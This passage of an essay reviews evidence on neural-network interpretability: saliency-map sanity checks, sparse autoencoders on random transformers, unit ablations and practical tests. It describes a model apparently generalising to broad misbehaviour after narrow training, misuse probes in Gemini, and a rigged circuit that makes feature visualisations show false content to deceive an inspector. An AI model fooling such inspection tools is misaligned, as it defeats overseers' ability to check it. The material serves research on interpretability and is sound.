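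Comparing networks with the systems they replaced makes the sceptical argument stronger. The winner of the 2011 ImageNet contest already used features built from edges, so AlexNet's edge detectors can't explain why it scored ten percentage points higher.

But people do understand some features that were new to them. Nobody had designed high-low frequency detectors, and researchers can now explain from the weights how they work. Olah and Cammarata also wrote a curve detector by hand after studying a trained one, for a task that classical computer vision had arguably never solved. In these cases, researchers learned something from the network, contrary to the sceptical argument.

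### Saliency maps that look like edge detection

Several common methods produce understandable results even from networks that have learned nothing. This is a problem for the hopeful argument, which assumes that when a feature looks understandable, the researcher has understood something about the network.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing the weights of Inception v3, a trained image classifier, with random numbers in 17 stages, from the last layers to the first. After each stage they drew a new saliency map for the same photograph of a bird. A map that explains what the network has learned should change when the learned weights are gone. Plain gradient maps, which the Oxford group had introduced, did change. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the layers, stayed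 almost the same. These maps also looked strikingly like the output of an ordinary edge detector, which uses no neural network.

Even a single random filter can produce this effect. Suppose a row of pixels has the values

10, 10, 10, 2, 2, 2,

and a network has one filter with the random weights −0.4 and 0.7. At each position it multiplies a pixel by −0.4 and the pixel's right neighbour by 0.7, and adds the two products. It sets negative results to zero, then adds up the results for the whole row. In the flat regions all the results are positive, so brightening a pixel by 1 raises the output by 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. At the edge the result is −2.6, which becomes 0. The last bright pixel therefore affects the output only through the weight 0.7, and the first dark pixel only through −0.4. Without signs, the saliency map for the four inner pixels is

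0.3, 0.7, 0.4, 0.3.

It marks the edge, although the network has never seen a photograph before.

Such maps are persuasive because people expect a bird recogniser to use a bird's outline, and so take a map that shows the outline as confirmation. Adebayo and colleagues warned of this confirmation bias. They also found a problem with two methods that multiply the gradient by the picture. After the weights were randomised, the bird was still visible in these maps, but the signs of the values no longer agreed with those in the original map, a change that a person looking at the maps would probably have missed.

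Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, defended guided backpropagation by criticising the test pictures. When a photograph has a single object in the middle, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object, so similar maps don't prove that the method ignores the weights. They put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only objects from one list, which included the espresso but not the baboon. The maps from guided backpropagation then highlighted the espresso, while those for a random network highlighted both objects. The method therefore does depend on the weights, at least in some tasks. This correction is fair, but someone with an ordinary photograph of one bird still can't tell from the map whether the network has learned anything.

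Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a transformer designed to be easier to interpret. Randomizing the model's weights changed its maps considerably.

### Feature visualisations that a network can fake

Activation maximisation, the search for a picture that excites a unit, supplied much of the evidence for features in InceptionV1. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can make the method display whatever they like. They started with a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts, and trained a small classifier E that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for the artificial pictures that arise during the search. They then built a new unit,

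A = max(0, D − k·E) + max(0, F − k·(1 − E)),

where k is a very large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A equals F. During the search, E is 0, so A equals D. The unit responds to feathers in every photograph, but the method produces a picture of a doughnut. When Geirhos and colleagues did this to every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1, its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could even make the units display the Mona Lisa.

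A company could in theory use this trick to deceive an inspector, but ordinary networks don't contain such a circuit. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. If a picture produced for the "cat" unit really shows what the network looks for in cats, it should activate much the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. For each layer they compared the patterns of activity using a rank correlation s, and calculated in effect

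similarity = ( s(photo, picture) − s(photo, other photo) ) / ( s(photo, same-class photo) − s(photo, other photo) ),

where "picture" is the artificial picture for the photograph's own category and "other photo" belongs to a different category. If two cats had a correlation of 0.50, a cat and an aeroplane 0.30, and a cat and the artificial cat 0.31, the similarity would be 0.05. In the first two thirds of InceptionV1's layers it was close to zero, and it rose only in the last third. For most of the network, the artificial cat had about as much in common with a real cat as an aeroplane did.

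This result concerns pictures for the last layer, where each unit stands for a category. It doesn't directly affect the curve detectors in the fifth layer, which Cammarata and colleagues had also tested with photographs, drawings and the weights. Geirhos and colleagues still consider the method useful for exploration, but recommend combining it with other evidence before relying on it. Olah's group had given similar advice. This defence is convincing where researchers followed that advice, but they spent only a few minutes on some of the 1,056 units in the InceptionV1 catalogue.

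### Readable entries in random language models

Features that appear in many networks are less likely to be accidents of one training run. But a feature can also recur for reasons unrelated to what networks learn. For example, mel-like filters recur in speech networks partly because researchers put them there before training.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found another reason in language models. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. They then gave a second language model examples of text that activated an entry and had it write an explanation. To score the explanation, they gave it to a language model with passages in which some words were marked, and had that model judge whether the marks were in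 the right places. For the largest model they tested, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, so entries from the untrained network were about as easy to explain as entries from the trained one.

The entries were readable because text is already made of readable parts. If a model always represents the word "cat" by the same list of numbers, random layers will turn that list into a different but consistent one. A sparse autoencoder can find this new list, and "the word cat" explains it very well. When Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random list each time a word occurred, the scores fell almost to chance.

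Defenders of sparse autoencoders can cite the same experiments in reply, because entries from trained and random models differed in a way that the scores did not reflect. Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of each entry's activity across different words. An entry that responds only to "cat" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight words has 3 bits. Entropy increased from layer to layer in trained models, whereas entries in random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few words. Training therefore seems to produce more abstract features. They also point out that an autoencoder may describe a random network correctly, since even a random network does something to its input. They object to treating a high score as proof that the network learned the feature.

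In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, the entries' directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, training could move each direction only a little, keeping its cosine similarity with the starting direction at 0.8 or higher. In a third, the weights that determine when an entry becomes active were random. The table gives their main comparison on the language model Gemma 2. The best possible score is 1.

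| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in the model's activity reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of automatic explanations | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Identifying a concept from a few entries | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

They also created artificial activity in 100 units from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they reproduced 71% of the variation in the activity. The fourth recovered 43%, and all four mainly found the most common features.

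That last result gives the sceptical argument new support, because if researchers mostly find common features, and common features are more likely to be familiar, their inventory will make a network look more familiar than it is. The reply is that the random versions were only partly random, since training could still adjust some of their weights. The design that recovered 43% also recovered 99.9% when all the features were equally common, so autoencoders can find the true features under favourable conditions. But Korznikov and colleagues could show this only because they knew the true features, which nobody knows for a real language model.

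### The effect of removing selective units

A feature can be real and understandable and still have little influence on what a network does. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each unit preferred one category:

selectivity = (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂),

where m₁ is the unit's average response to its favourite category and m₂ its average response to the others. A unit that responds to cats with 3 and to everything else with 1 has a selectivity of 0.5. Morcos and colleagues then removed units from three trained networks and found that losing a highly selective unit generally did no more damage than losing an unselective one. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 it tended to do less. They suggested that methods based on selective units, including activation maximisation, might mislead researchers about how networks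 work.

The laboratory behind Network Dissection replied within months. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed a unit that responded to beds from an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, in line with the earlier result, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Overall accuracy is the average over all 365 categories, so a loss of 23 points in one of them lowers it by only 0.06. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy for waterfalls by 50 points. When Zhou and colleagues removed units one at a time from the last convolutional layer, more than half of the removals lowered some category's accuracy by over 10 points.

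The reply is a good one, because someone who knows that a unit responds to beds can guess that removing it will lower accuracy on bedrooms and hostels, and the experiment confirms this. Morcos and colleagues had also noted that they measured preferences for categories, not for features such as edges or fur, so their result didn't rule out that units with preferences for such features matter. Still, one unit is rarely the whole explanation. Removing the five most important units for a category lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) likewise reports that some units mattered for most categories, some for only a few and some for none, and that several units could represent the same feature.

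### Practical tests of interpretability

Engineers can also judge an explanation by whether it helps them do something. Sparse autoencoders did poorly on several such tests in 2025. In Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests, they fell furthest behind simple probes when the requests differed from the training examples. *AxBench*, by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, compared ways to detect a concept in a language model and ways to make the model write about that concept. Simpler methods beat sparse autoencoders at both tasks, and the best way to make the model write about a concept was to ask for it in the prompt. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders on 113 classification tasks, including ones with few or mislabelled examples, and found no consistent advantage over ordinary probes.

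These tasks all used concepts that the researchers could name beforehand. If researchers have a thousand requests labelled "harmful" or "harmless", they can train a probe directly on the labels, but with an autoencoder they have to find an entry that happens to match them. Kenny Peng and colleagues therefore recommended in 2025 that researchers use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts rather than to act on known ones.

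Some of the later successes fit this advice. In June 2025, OpenAI researchers studied why a language model trained to give bad advice in one area also began to behave badly in others. They compared the entries of a sparse autoencoder before and after the training and found that one associated with villainous characters had become more active. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the altered model behave better. The researchers didn't need to guess the concept in advance. This is also stronger evidence than a readable label, because changing the entry changed the behaviour.

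Other successes involve simpler tools. Researchers at Google DeepMind reported in January 2026 that probes for detecting misuse, redesigned to work on long inputs, were running in versions of Gemini that the public used. Such a probe reads the network's activity, which saves the cost of having a second large model check every request, but it doesn't explain how the network produced that activity.

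Recent assessments have been cautious. The Google DeepMind team announced in late 2025 that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on practical problems with measurable results. Korznikov and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that the usual measures are not enough to establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features, and proposed that researchers always compare autoencoders with partly random versions of them.

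### Accuracy, guarantees and understanding

The vision researchers of 2012 wanted accuracy, guarantees and understanding, and the findings about familiar features affect these demands differently. Networks had largely met the demand for accuracy before anyone interpreted them. The ConvNeXt experiments add only that a network can use textbook filters without losing much accuracy. But interpretability tools now face a similar demand, because they have to beat simpler methods on real tasks. Losing an early comparison doesn't settle whether they will succeed, since LeCun's network also lost to SIFT on Caltech-101.

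Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, no method that relies only on a unit's highest and lowest responses can guarantee a better prediction of its other responses than the midpoint between those two. Such a method can't even guarantee to tell whether a response will be nearer the highest or the lowest. Suppose a unit has a single input between 0 and 1, and a search finds its lowest response, 0, at the input 0 and its highest, 1, at the input 1. The response at 0.25 could still be almost anything between 0 and 1, so the safest guess is 0.5, which may be wrong by half the range.

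Knowing more about the unit can help. If its response never changes by more than 1.2 times the change in the input, the response at 0.25 must lie between 0.1 and 0.3. Scattering networks and Gabor layers have such limits, though the limits may be too loose to be useful in a large network. Finding a Gabor filter in an ordinary network after training gives no such limit for the layers above it, so it doesn't give engineers the guarantee they wanted.

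The tests on random networks matter for understanding because they show that a readable map or entry can reflect the picture, the text or the method instead of what the network learned. Removing the bed unit comes closer to what engineers wanted, because it shows which categories depend on the unit. This would help someone repair the network, much as Belongie's explanation of the pumpkin would help someone improve the tiger detector. The eight patterns are more useful scientifically, because they connect trained filters with a theory of how images should be blurred and compared. But the edge filters would not have explained to an engineer in 2012 why AlexNet could tell apart so many more things than a system built on SIFT, because SIFT had edge filters too.
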